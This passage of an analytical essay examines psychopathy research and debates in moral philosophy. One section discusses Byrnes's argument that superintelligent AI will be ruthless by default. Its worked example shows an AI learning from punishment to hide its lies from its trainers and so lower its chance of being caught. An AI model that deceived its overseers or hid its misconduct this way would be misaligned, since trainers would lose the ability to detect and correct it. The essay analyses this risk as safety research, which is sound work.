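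Two results described earlier are evidence against a general shortage of arousal. In Blair's study, psychopathic prisoners sweated less than others at pictures of distress but not at threatening pictures, whereas low arousal should have weakened both responses. In Newman's, psychopathic prisoners had a normal fear response when the threat was part of their task. Byrnes could say that psychopaths have the usual capacity for arousal but rarely direct their attention to other people, but then the underlying problem would be attention.

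Byrnes also suggests that arousal may intensify everything good or bad, not only social rewards. He finds this more elegant, and it would explain why people with more psychopathic traits needed less money to accept electric shocks to themselves. But low arousal would then weaken hunger and pain too, so sociopathy would no longer be a loss of social rewards in particular.

Even in the original version, the cause of sociopathy isn't specifically social, because the same arousal system also responds to spiders. A sociopath's circuits for sympathy and approval would be intact but receive too weak a signal. Byrnes's model implies that social motives are separable in one of the four senses, which is that they have their own circuit, but sociopathy wouldn't be damage to that circuit. This is less of a problem for the argument about values, because low arousal isn't the same as low intelligence.

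### Cameron Berg's two deficits

Cameron Berg has also written about psychopathy and AI safety. He thinks the cold, manipulative side of psychopathy comes mainly from a failure to take other people's perspectives automatically, and the impulsive, antisocial side from a failure to learn from punishment. As evidence, he cites Drayton's experiment with dots on the walls and Blair's game, in which psychopathic players kept pressing for numbers that lost them points.

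Both experiments have other possible explanations, which earlier sections described. Blair's game also doesn't show that the second fault belongs to the impulsive side of psychopathy, because it compared psychopathic people with others and did not compare the two sides. For the first fault, Berg's account has to assume that people who notice distress will dislike causing it. An interrogator, however, may register a prisoner's fear automatically and use it to decide what to threaten next. The argument about values is about the motive Berg's account assumes, the dislike of causing distress.

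In a reply to Berg, Byrnes suggested that the causation runs the other way, with most people getting into the habit of thinking about others because it feels good, and people with weak social rewards never acquiring the habit. He also proposed that Blair's players may have pressed for bad numbers because they found it fun to see what would happen. To test the first suggestion, researchers could pay callous people to practise taking other people's perspectives. If Berg is right, they should become more considerate as the habit forms, but if Byrnes is right, they should get better at perspective-taking, stop when the money stops, and be no more generous.

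Berg argues that we should never build an AI agent that can choose whether to consider its effects on others, or one that can't learn from punishment. This may not be enough, because an AI could model everyone's feelings all the time and, like the interrogator, use that knowledge to manipulate them.

### Byrnes's argument about artificial minds

In February 2026 Byrnes used his view of social drives to make a prediction about AI, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument runs as follows:

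1. An AI that can run companies or make scientific discoveries can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations are known to work in practice. Either the AI has goals and searches for ways to achieve them, or it imitates skilled people.
3. An AI that searches for ways to achieve goals will use any means that work, including lies and theft, unless someone prevents it.
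4. In people, evolution prevented this with social instincts. Nobody knows how to build an equivalent into an AI.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on goals and search.
6. So a superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

The third step doesn't require anyone to give the AI a cruel goal. Suppose an AI gains 4 by lying but loses 10 if its trainers catch it. With a 30 per cent risk of being caught, lying is worth 4 − (0.3 × 10) = 1. If the AI hides the lie better and cuts the risk to 5 per cent, lying is worth 3.5, so it learns from the punishment to hide its lies. Suppose a person in the same position also loses 5 from imagining how a friend would react. Lying is then worth −4 to him at the higher risk and −1.5 at the lower, so he tells the truth in both cases. In Byrnes's model, approval reward works this way because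 thoughts can trigger it even when nobody else will ever find out.

Sympathy alone wouldn't make such an AI safe. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. He thinks approval reward usually stops them. A powerful agent with only the sympathy reward might force happiness on everyone.

Byrnes makes an exception for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, and he thinks they get almost all their abilities from this. Since most people aren't ruthless, a good imitation of them won't be either. He argues that relying on imitation also limits what these models can do. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented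 language, science and industry. He thinks the language models of early 2026 could not do anything similar, because they can imitate a student before and after a month of study but not the process of learning something nobody has taught before.

### Objections from readers

Readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* challenged several of these steps. One asked how anyone could know there are only two explanations. Another pointed out that people also learn by noticing surprising things, which is neither imitation nor a search for ways to get what they want. Byrnes's second step may describe the methods that have worked so far, but it doesn't rule out other methods or mixtures of the two.

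A more specific objection from Byrnes is that a language model that keeps learning would need some objective to tell good new ideas from bad ones, and that this objective would gradually replace whatever decency the model had learned from people. If each round of learning replaced 5 per cent of the remaining human influence, less than 5 per cent of the original would be left after 60 rounds. But a reader replied that developers could continue training the model's character throughout. If that training made up a fifth of every round, its share of the influence would settle at 20 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Nobody knows whether 20 per cent would be enough. The reader also suggested that a model with good values would use them to interpret new experience, as people do.

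Another reader argued that the box shows a failure to imitate people well, not a limit on imitation. People invent things, so a perfect imitation of people would too, presumably with human scruples. This is a good objection to the claim that imitation can never lead to superintelligence. Byrnes answers that predicting what people write doesn't teach a model how their minds change as they learn. That is a claim about present methods, and better ones might not have this limitation.

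Results since February 2026 suggest that his limits are too tight. Language models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In one number theory proof, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did not translate the problem from analysis into probability, as everyone working on the subject had done since a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős because it seemed natural. The model stayed within analysis and found an efficient argument that mathematicians had overlooked, so it can't have got that argument by copying the usual approach.

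The proof is a problem for Byrnes's exemption of language models, although he never claimed that they only repeat what they have read, and one proof is far from a new civilisation in a box. After learning to predict text, these models are trained further with rewards for success, such as getting the right answer. If imitation produced the proof, it can take a model further beyond human work than he allowed, and a highly capable AI might not need to be ruthless. If the later training produced it, goals and rewards already shape language models more than he thought, and by his own argument the models are less exempt. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by checking whether models lie and cheat more as the share of reward-based training grows.

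### Possible minds and default minds

Byrnes concludes that a mind can be highly intelligent without caring about anyone, and that an artificial mind will be like that unless somebody prevents it. Psychopathy is evidence for the first claim. Some people have nearly normal intelligence but much less concern for others than most, so there is no sign that a mind needs a normal amount of concern to think well. Concluding that a mind could think well with no concern at all is still an extrapolation, because people with high psychopathy scores often care about those closest to them and like to be admired.

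Human cases can neither prove nor disprove the second claim, which is about what a method of building minds usually produces. The minds we know of are closer to one example than to billions of independent ones, because all people inherited their brains from the same ancestors and language models learned from what people wrote. An imaginary optimist in Byrnes's essay says that almost none of these minds are ruthless sociopaths, but that shows little about an AI that learned in some other way.

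Sociopaths don't show how an AI without social drives would behave by default either. If Byrnes's own theory is right, sociopaths have the same evolved social circuits as everyone else, but with a weaker signal. They also grew up among people who taught them rules and could punish them for breaking those rules. An AI without social drives would differ from them in all these ways, and could be more or less ruthless. Its behaviour would depend on what its training rewarded and whether it had learned from people. To study this, researchers would have to train agents with and without social rewards, and with and without human examples, and compare how each kind treats others when it has nothing to gain from them.

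## What psychopathy shows about moral judgment and moral motivation

Byrnes uses sociopaths to argue about where concern for other people comes from, while philosophers have used them to argue about whether moral motivation is part of moral judgment. Moral motivation means being moved to act by the judgment that something is right or wrong. Suppose a man says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. If he can sincerely believe what he says and not care, the motivation is separate from the judgment. If he can't, it is part of the judgment, and he doesn't really think that stealing is wrong.

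### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes several versions:

- Strong internalism: necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least slightly motivated to do it.
- Conditional internalism: necessarily, anyone who sincerely makes such a judgment is motivated if she also meets a further condition. For Michael Smith, the condition is that she is practically rational. For James Dreier, it is that she is psychologically normal.
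- Deferred internalism: necessarily, either she is motivated or some connected moral judgments come with motivation. These might be her own earlier judgments or, on some accounts, those of her community.

Externalists deny that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is necessary. They agree that moral judgments usually motivate people, but think this takes a further desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be a good person. Almost everyone might have such a desire, so the connection could be very reliable and still have exceptions.

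Strong internalism requires only that a person who makes a moral judgment have some motivation to act on it, even if other motives outweigh it. *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) gives the example of someone who thinks he should drive a friend to the airport but lies about having other plans. His behavior is consistent with internalism if he felt some inclination to go.

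Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation changes when their moral judgments do. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. He objects that a good person cares directly about other people's welfare. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that someone can have both. That seems right, since a nurse can want to relieve her patients' pain and also want to do the right thing, and the second desire would help her adopt a new concern when she changes her mind about what is right.

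Deferred internalism is a response to cases in which people lose their moral motivation. An aid worker might decide after 20 years that she has done enough, and no longer feel moved to help the poor, yet still think she ought to. She isn't depressed or confused, and she seems to mean what she says. Strong internalism has trouble explaining her case, but deferred internalism allows for it because the same judgment used to move her.

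### The argument from the amoralist

Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgments but is completely unmoved by them an amoralist. The argument against strong internalism is short:

1. If strong internalism is true, nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without having some motivation to avoid it.
2. An amoralist sincerely judges that an act is wrong.
3. The amoralist has no motivation at all to avoid it.
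4. So if an amoralist is possible, strong internalism is false.

An imaginary amoralist would be enough to refute internalism, but internalists deny that anybody can really imagine one. They say we are picturing someone who doesn't mean what he says. The philosopher R. M. Hare (not the psychologist who devised the PCL-R) called this using moral words in "inverted commas". A criminal who tells a judge that he did wrong may mean only that other people call it wrong.

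Adina Roskies tried to resolve the deadlock with evidence from real people. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argued that patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged in adulthood are amoralists. Her evidence for step 2 was their intact moral reasoning and ordinary answers to moral questions. For step 3, it was their poor conduct and how little they sweat when they see disturbing pictures.

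These patients are better examples than psychopaths in one way, because they had normal moral lives before the injury and presumably learned what moral words mean. But they don't refute deferred internalism, because their moral judgments did motivate them before the injury.

Step 3 is the weaker part of Roskies's argument, because a person can want to do something without sweating, and bad conduct doesn't show that a motive is absent. Suppose a man would gain 5 by keeping a watch he borrowed, and his judgment that this is wrong counts for 1 against it. He keeps the watch, just as he would if the judgment counted for nothing. He would return it only if the gain fell below 1, so researchers would have to tempt the patients with very small rewards to detect such a weak motive. Even patients who refused might do so from habit. Philosophers already disagree about why people injured as adults are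 rarely violent. Some think their moral judgments still move them a little, and others think they are used to behaving peacefully.

Psychopathy is a doubtful counterexample to strong internalism for the same reason. Strong internalism allows moral motivation to be weak, and in the experiments described earlier, people with stronger psychopathic traits usually gave others less weight, but still some.

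### Whether amoralists mean what they say

Internalists have mostly attacked step 2. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine suggested that the patients lack moral concepts or use moral words only in "inverted commas", to report what other people call right or wrong. They also suggested that the patients may be motivated after all. Michael Cholbi accepted that the patients understand moral concepts and reason well with them, but he doubted that they hold moral beliefs, since they might only be working out what would follow if certain moral claims were true.

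Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered with an example. Someone can see that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is also wrong to sell them, without believing that either is wrong. But he can't answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" on that basis, because to say yes he has to accept some moral claim outright. The patients answer such questions the same way other people do.

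Cholbi also argued that a person believes something only if she behaves as believers characteristically do. Roskies replied that if "characteristically" means always, the argument assumes the internalism Cholbi is trying to defend, and if it means usually, the patients can be exceptions. She compared them to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts and events but keep the ones they had. Nobody doubts that those people believe what they remember. On her model, the ventromedial cortex is needed to acquire moral concepts and to connect moral judgments with emotion and motivation, but not to keep concepts a person already has.

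This is a good answer to Cholbi, and it fits cases where damage in infancy left people with poor moral understanding. But most psychopathic people were callous as children, so they may never have acquired ordinary moral beliefs.

Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, develops that possibility using the philosopher Iris Murdoch's comparison of moral judgment to vision. Denham describes Dan, a successful media personality who felt nothing at his best friend's funeral and realised that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died. He could still talk about morality as other people do. To explain what might be missing, Denham imagines someone with brain damage who sees the lines and colours of a painting but can't see what it depicts. With a long enough book of rules, this person could work out that certain shapes represent a tree. A psychopathic person might similarly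 use rules to identify wrongs without seeing them as wrong. Denham concludes that psychopathy supports the idea that moral judgment and moral motivation depend on each other.

The comparison explains how someone could give the right answers and still be missing something. But the man with the rulebook correctly believes that the painting depicts a tree, although he reached that belief in an unusual way. A psychopathic man might likewise believe that cruelty is wrong without perceiving cruelty the way Murdoch thought good people do. If so, motivation is part of one way of making moral judgments, but strong internalism is still false because someone can also make them without being motivated.

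### Limiting internalism to normal minds

A conditional internalist can accept that the patients make sincere moral judgments and feel nothing. She can say that her view applies only to people who are practically rational, or normal, and that the patients aren't.

Roskies thinks that limiting internalism to practically rational people makes it uninteresting. If being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then practically rational people want to do so by definition. This applies to choosing a dentist as much as to keeping a promise, so we learn nothing from it about morality in particular. She concludes that internalism is either trivial or false.

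Her dilemma works against some versions, but Smith says more about rationality than this. As Zarpentine explains, Smith holds that a person has a reason to do whatever he would do if he were fully rational. Full rationality requires, roughly, having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. This is a substantial claim about psychopathic people, because it implies that if one of them had a real reason to spare his victim, he would want to once he knew all the facts and thought about them properly.

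Nobody can run that experiment. There is little evidence that better reasoning has this effect. Callousness is only weakly related to IQ, and in the social discounting study, people who did better on a reasoning test were slightly less generous. But IQ tests don't measure how well people deliberate about what to want, so Smith could say that they leave out the part of rationality that matters.

The claim that moral judgments motivate psychologically normal people has a similar difficulty. If being normal includes having ordinary moral motivation, the claim is trivial. If it means having a healthy human brain, the claim could be informative, but externalists could accept the pattern it describes. They already think that moral judgments reliably motivate most people because of human nature.

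Another proposal is to widen internalism. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, points out that psychopaths and patients with ventromedial damage neglect their own interests as well as other people's. She suggests that internalism should be about what someone judges he ought to do, all things considered, whether for moral or prudential reasons. This would explain why the two kinds of neglect occur together, but it doesn't successfully defend internalism. The patient EVR spent whole days shaving and washing his hair when he had a job to go to. If he judged that he ought, all things considered, to go to work, and this didn't move him at all, he is a counterexample to the wider view too.

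### Deciding what counts as a moral judgment

In 2016 the philosopher Victor Kumar argued that externalists and internalists both beg the question, because each side chooses a test for moral judgment that guarantees its answer. Externalists count a psychopathic man's statement as a moral judgment because he applies the right words to the right acts, while internalists refuse to count it because it doesn't motivate him.

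Kumar addressed this problem by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, something whose nature we have to discover, as chemists discovered what water is. Drawing on psychological research, he proposed that people treat moral rules as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. By that test, he thought, psychopathic people's capacity for moral judgment is impaired but not absent, so they aren't clear counterexamples to internalism. But he thought they still count against internalism, because it can't explain their moral deficits.

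This is an improvement, since researchers can find out whether a man thinks hitting would be wrong even if it were allowed, without asking whether he hits anyone. But Kumar's diagnosis depends on the moral/conventional task, and total psychopathy scores didn't predict performance on the forced-choice version. If psychopathic people pass, their judgments count as moral by his own test, and the dispute is again about whether they have any motivation. The facts about brain injury are also unsettled. Roskies says patients with ventromedial damage can tell moral rules from conventional ones, while Jasser lists insensitivity to that distinction among their symptoms.

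Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the researchers who ran the forced-choice experiment, doubted in 2014 that the data could settle whether internalism is true. Psychopaths would be counterexamples only if they made genuine moral judgments and had no moral motivation, and the evidence establishes neither.

Sinnott-Armstrong has since become more confident that psychopaths' moral judgments aren't genuine. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he describes experiments with prisoners based on research into implicit bias. A word such as "murder" should automatically prompt a negative response in less than a second. Words for moral wrongs had this effect on prisoners with low psychopathy scores, but little or none on those with high scores. Both groups responded normally to unpleasant things with no moral significance. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths lack the implicit attitudes that normally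 accompany moral judgment, and that they use moral language in inverted commas.

The comparison with implicit bias weakens his conclusion. Many people sincerely believe all races are equal and still have automatic negative reactions to some of them. We don't usually say these people are only pretending. If a belief can be sincere when the automatic reaction contradicts it, it can presumably be sincere when the reaction is missing. Words like "murder" also describe people getting hurt, so the results might come from a weak response to suffering. Testing wrongs without an obvious victim, such as tax fraud, would help separate the two explanations.

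### Emotion or reason

Philosophers have also used psychopathy to argue about whether moral judgment depends on emotion, as sentimentalists think, or on reason, as rationalists think.

Shaun Nichols holds that ordinary morality combines a set of rules with an emotional response to suffering. People care more about the rule against hitting than the rule against talking in class because hitting upsets them. On this account, a psychopath has learned the rules but lacks the emotional response.

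Jesse Prinz goes further and argues that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. Since emotions motivate people, he concludes that moral judgments do too, which makes him an internalist. He cites brain scans showing that people enter emotional states when they make moral judgments, and experiments in which disgust made people judge wrongs more harshly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these findings fit equally well with the view that emotions merely accompany moral judgments.

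Prinz also argues that deficits in several negative emotions make psychopaths insensitive to crimes against people, but that they have normal disgust and aren't known for sexual deviancy. This suggests that their moral attitudes to purity should be normal. In the pooled results on moral foundations, however, people with more psychopathic traits cared less about both purity and harm.

Prinz and Nichols have both appealed to what ordinary people say, with opposite results. Prinz cites a survey about a man who smokes marijuana without guilt and doesn't mind when others do, but says that it is wrong. Most people thought he didn't really believe that. Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Most thought he did understand that it was wrong. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. When people are asked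 "Does he understand that it's wrong?", they can check his answer against what they take to be a fact, while "Does he think it's wrong?" is only about his own attitude.

On the other side, Kennett and Heidi Maibom trace psychopaths' moral failures to faults in practical reasoning. Maibom has argued that someone fixed on a goal may fail to ask, as Kant thought people should, whether everybody could act the same way. She has since come to doubt that psychopathy can settle the dispute. For example, either side could cite psychopaths' weak fear as evidence, because fear is an emotion but also helps people learn which choices are bad.

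These arguments need psychopathic people to be different in incompatible ways:

| Conclusion | What psychopathic people must be like |
|---|---|
| Externalism is true | Genuine moral judgments, no moral motivation |
| Moral judgment depends on emotion | Weak emotions, impaired moral judgment |
| Moral judgment depends on reason | Poor reasoning, impaired moral judgment |

A philosopher can't cite the same psychopath as evidence both that moral judgment survives without feeling and that it requires feeling. Psychopathic adults seem to judge ordinary, deliberate harm much as other people do, which poses a problem for simple versions of both sentimentalism and rationalism. A sentimentalist can make the weaker claim that people need emotion only to learn morality, and the few patients with brain injuries from infancy give this some support.

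### Selective use of the evidence

When each theory depends on a different fact, its defenders can easily notice only the studies that support that fact. *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, by Jalava and Griffiths, describes misreadings of four kinds of evidence: case studies, the moral/conventional task, fear conditioning and the recognition of facial expressions. All four are more mixed than philosophers would gather from a few famous experiments.

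David Shoemaker argued that psychopaths aren't criminally responsible because their emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replied that this argument is ambiguous about the emotional deficit, the insensitivity to reasons and the moral judgments. For example, someone can be insensitive to a reason because he doesn't recognise it, or because he recognises it but isn't moved by it. Finlay argues that Shoemaker either shifts between meanings or contradicts the evidence.

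*Narrative approaches to the morality of persons with antisocial personalities* (2025) reports that many philosophers now think controlled experiments leave open whether psychopathic people understand morality well enough to be responsible. Sinnott-Armstrong disagrees and thinks courts should treat psychopaths as unable to appreciate that serious crimes are wrong, find them not guilty by reason of insanity or something similar, and confine them in secure treatment centres. The priming experiments are a narrow basis for such a large change, especially since he accepts that psychopathy comes in degrees.

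### Conscientious people with limited empathy

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett gives another argument for reason, which challenges the common explanation that psychopaths are indifferent to morality because they lack empathy. Researchers have also described autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing. Kennett wrote that some become "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010).

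If she is right, a lack of empathy can't be what makes someone amoral. She thinks autistic people can work out what they ought to do by looking for reasons and consistent rules, and that they act on their conclusions because they care about acting for good reasons. This is closer to Kant's account of morality than to Hume's, which bases morality on sympathy. In her view, psychopaths lack this concern for reasons.

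The weak point in Kennett's argument is the word "empathy", which can mean either reading other people's minds or caring about them. The earlier comparison with psychopathy suggested that autistic people may have trouble with the first and still do the second. Hume could easily explain why such people are kind. Kennett's cases show that a person can be conscientious without being good at reading minds, but her argument requires cases of people who are conscientious without much feeling for others.

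Other philosophers have drawn a harsher conclusion from the same premise. They argue that autistic people can't be full moral agents, because people must understand others to know what is good for them. Deborah Barnbaum takes the most extreme position, placing autistic people outside the moral community. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) disputes the philosophers' argument. Their argument seems wrong even if autistic people do misread others, because someone who can't tell what a friend needs can ask her. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* accepts that many autistic people have moral understanding and are rightly held accountable, and looks for a difference between autism and psychopathy that would explain this.

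To test Kennett's view properly, researchers could find people who respond weakly to others' distress, autistic or not, and check whether some of them keep promises and refuse to cheat even when this leaves them worse off and nobody would find out if they did otherwise. A few clear cases would support her view more than any number of autistic people who feel sympathy.

### One moral motive or several

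McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, suggests that at least three concerns make people moral. People care about others' welfare, about their own standing and the social order around them, and about being part of some larger order that gives life meaning. Hume's followers and Kennett both tend to look for just one source. McGeer thinks a strong wish for order explains the conscientiousness of some autistic people. If so, a feeling does move them after all, though it isn't sympathy.

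Psychopathic people seem to lack some of the three concerns more than others. Their concern for others' welfare is weak, especially for strangers. Their concern for social standing is largely present, since they enjoy admiration about as much as other people do and value power more. It may be incomplete, because researchers know much less about whether disapproval hurts them. It may also take a form that does little for morality, since a desire to dominate people may give someone a reason to break promises that a desire for respect would give him a reason to keep.

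Concern for a larger order is the hardest to measure. People with more psychopathic traits care slightly less about authority and purity, which people often connect with a religious or natural order. Many of those who score high on the PCL-R have no realistic long-term goals, but this trait belongs to the impulsive side of psychopathy, so callous people who aren't impulsive may have ordinary ideas about what their lives are for.

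If morality has several sources, weak sympathy doesn't necessarily make a person wicked. A callous person might behave well because he values his reputation or believes in a divine law. The callous people researchers find in prison would then mostly be those whose other concerns didn't make up for their weak sympathy. If so, among equally callous people, those who care more about order or their reputation should do less harm.

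### Three separate claims

The argument about values is about social motives and intelligence, while the philosophical dispute is about moral judgment and moral motivation. It is easy to slide from one to the other, so three claims need separating:

- Independence from intelligence: social motives are separable from intelligence.
- Independence from judgment: moral motivation is separable from moral judgment.
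- Identity: moral motivation is the same thing as social motivation.

The claim about intelligence doesn't imply either of the others. If four populations each include some clever people with no social motives, the claim about intelligence is true in all four.

| What the people are like | Is moral motivation separable from moral judgment? | Is moral motivation the same as social motivation? |
|---|---|---|
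| Clever people without social motives never make moral judgments. Everyone else's moral judgments move them, always through social motives. | No | Yes |
| Clever people without social motives make moral judgments and always feel moved by principle. So does everyone else. | No | No |
| Clever people without social motives make moral judgments and feel nothing. Social motives move everyone else. | Yes | Yes |
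| Some clever people without social motives act on principle, while others make the same judgments and feel nothing. | Yes | No |

Every combination is possible, so we can't use evidence that intelligence and sympathy vary independently to determine which population is most like ours. A clever man without social motives refutes internalism only if moral motivation requires social motives and he still makes genuine moral judgments. Kennett denies the first condition, and Prinz and Denham would deny the second.

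The identity claim is probably false as it stands. Social motives include the wish to dominate people, which often leads to immoral behaviour. Even sympathy can conflict with morality, as when an examiner feels sorry for a medical student and is tempted to pass her although she isn't safe to practise. If he fails her because he thinks he ought to, concern for her future patients may be part of the reason, but his concern for people he will never meet has to outweigh his sympathy for the student in front of him. Keeping a promise to a friend who has since died, and telling nobody, is even harder to explain by sympathy or a wish for approval.

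Moral motivation might still depend on social motives in a weaker way, by developing out of them. The promise-keeper may have learned to care about promises as a child because breaking them upset people he loved, and kept the habit after that reason had gone. Psychopathy could support this idea if children who respond weakly to others' distress and enjoy little closeness grew up less willing than others to keep rules when breaking them has no victim. It would count against the idea if they kept such rules as well as anyone and broke only those that protect other people.
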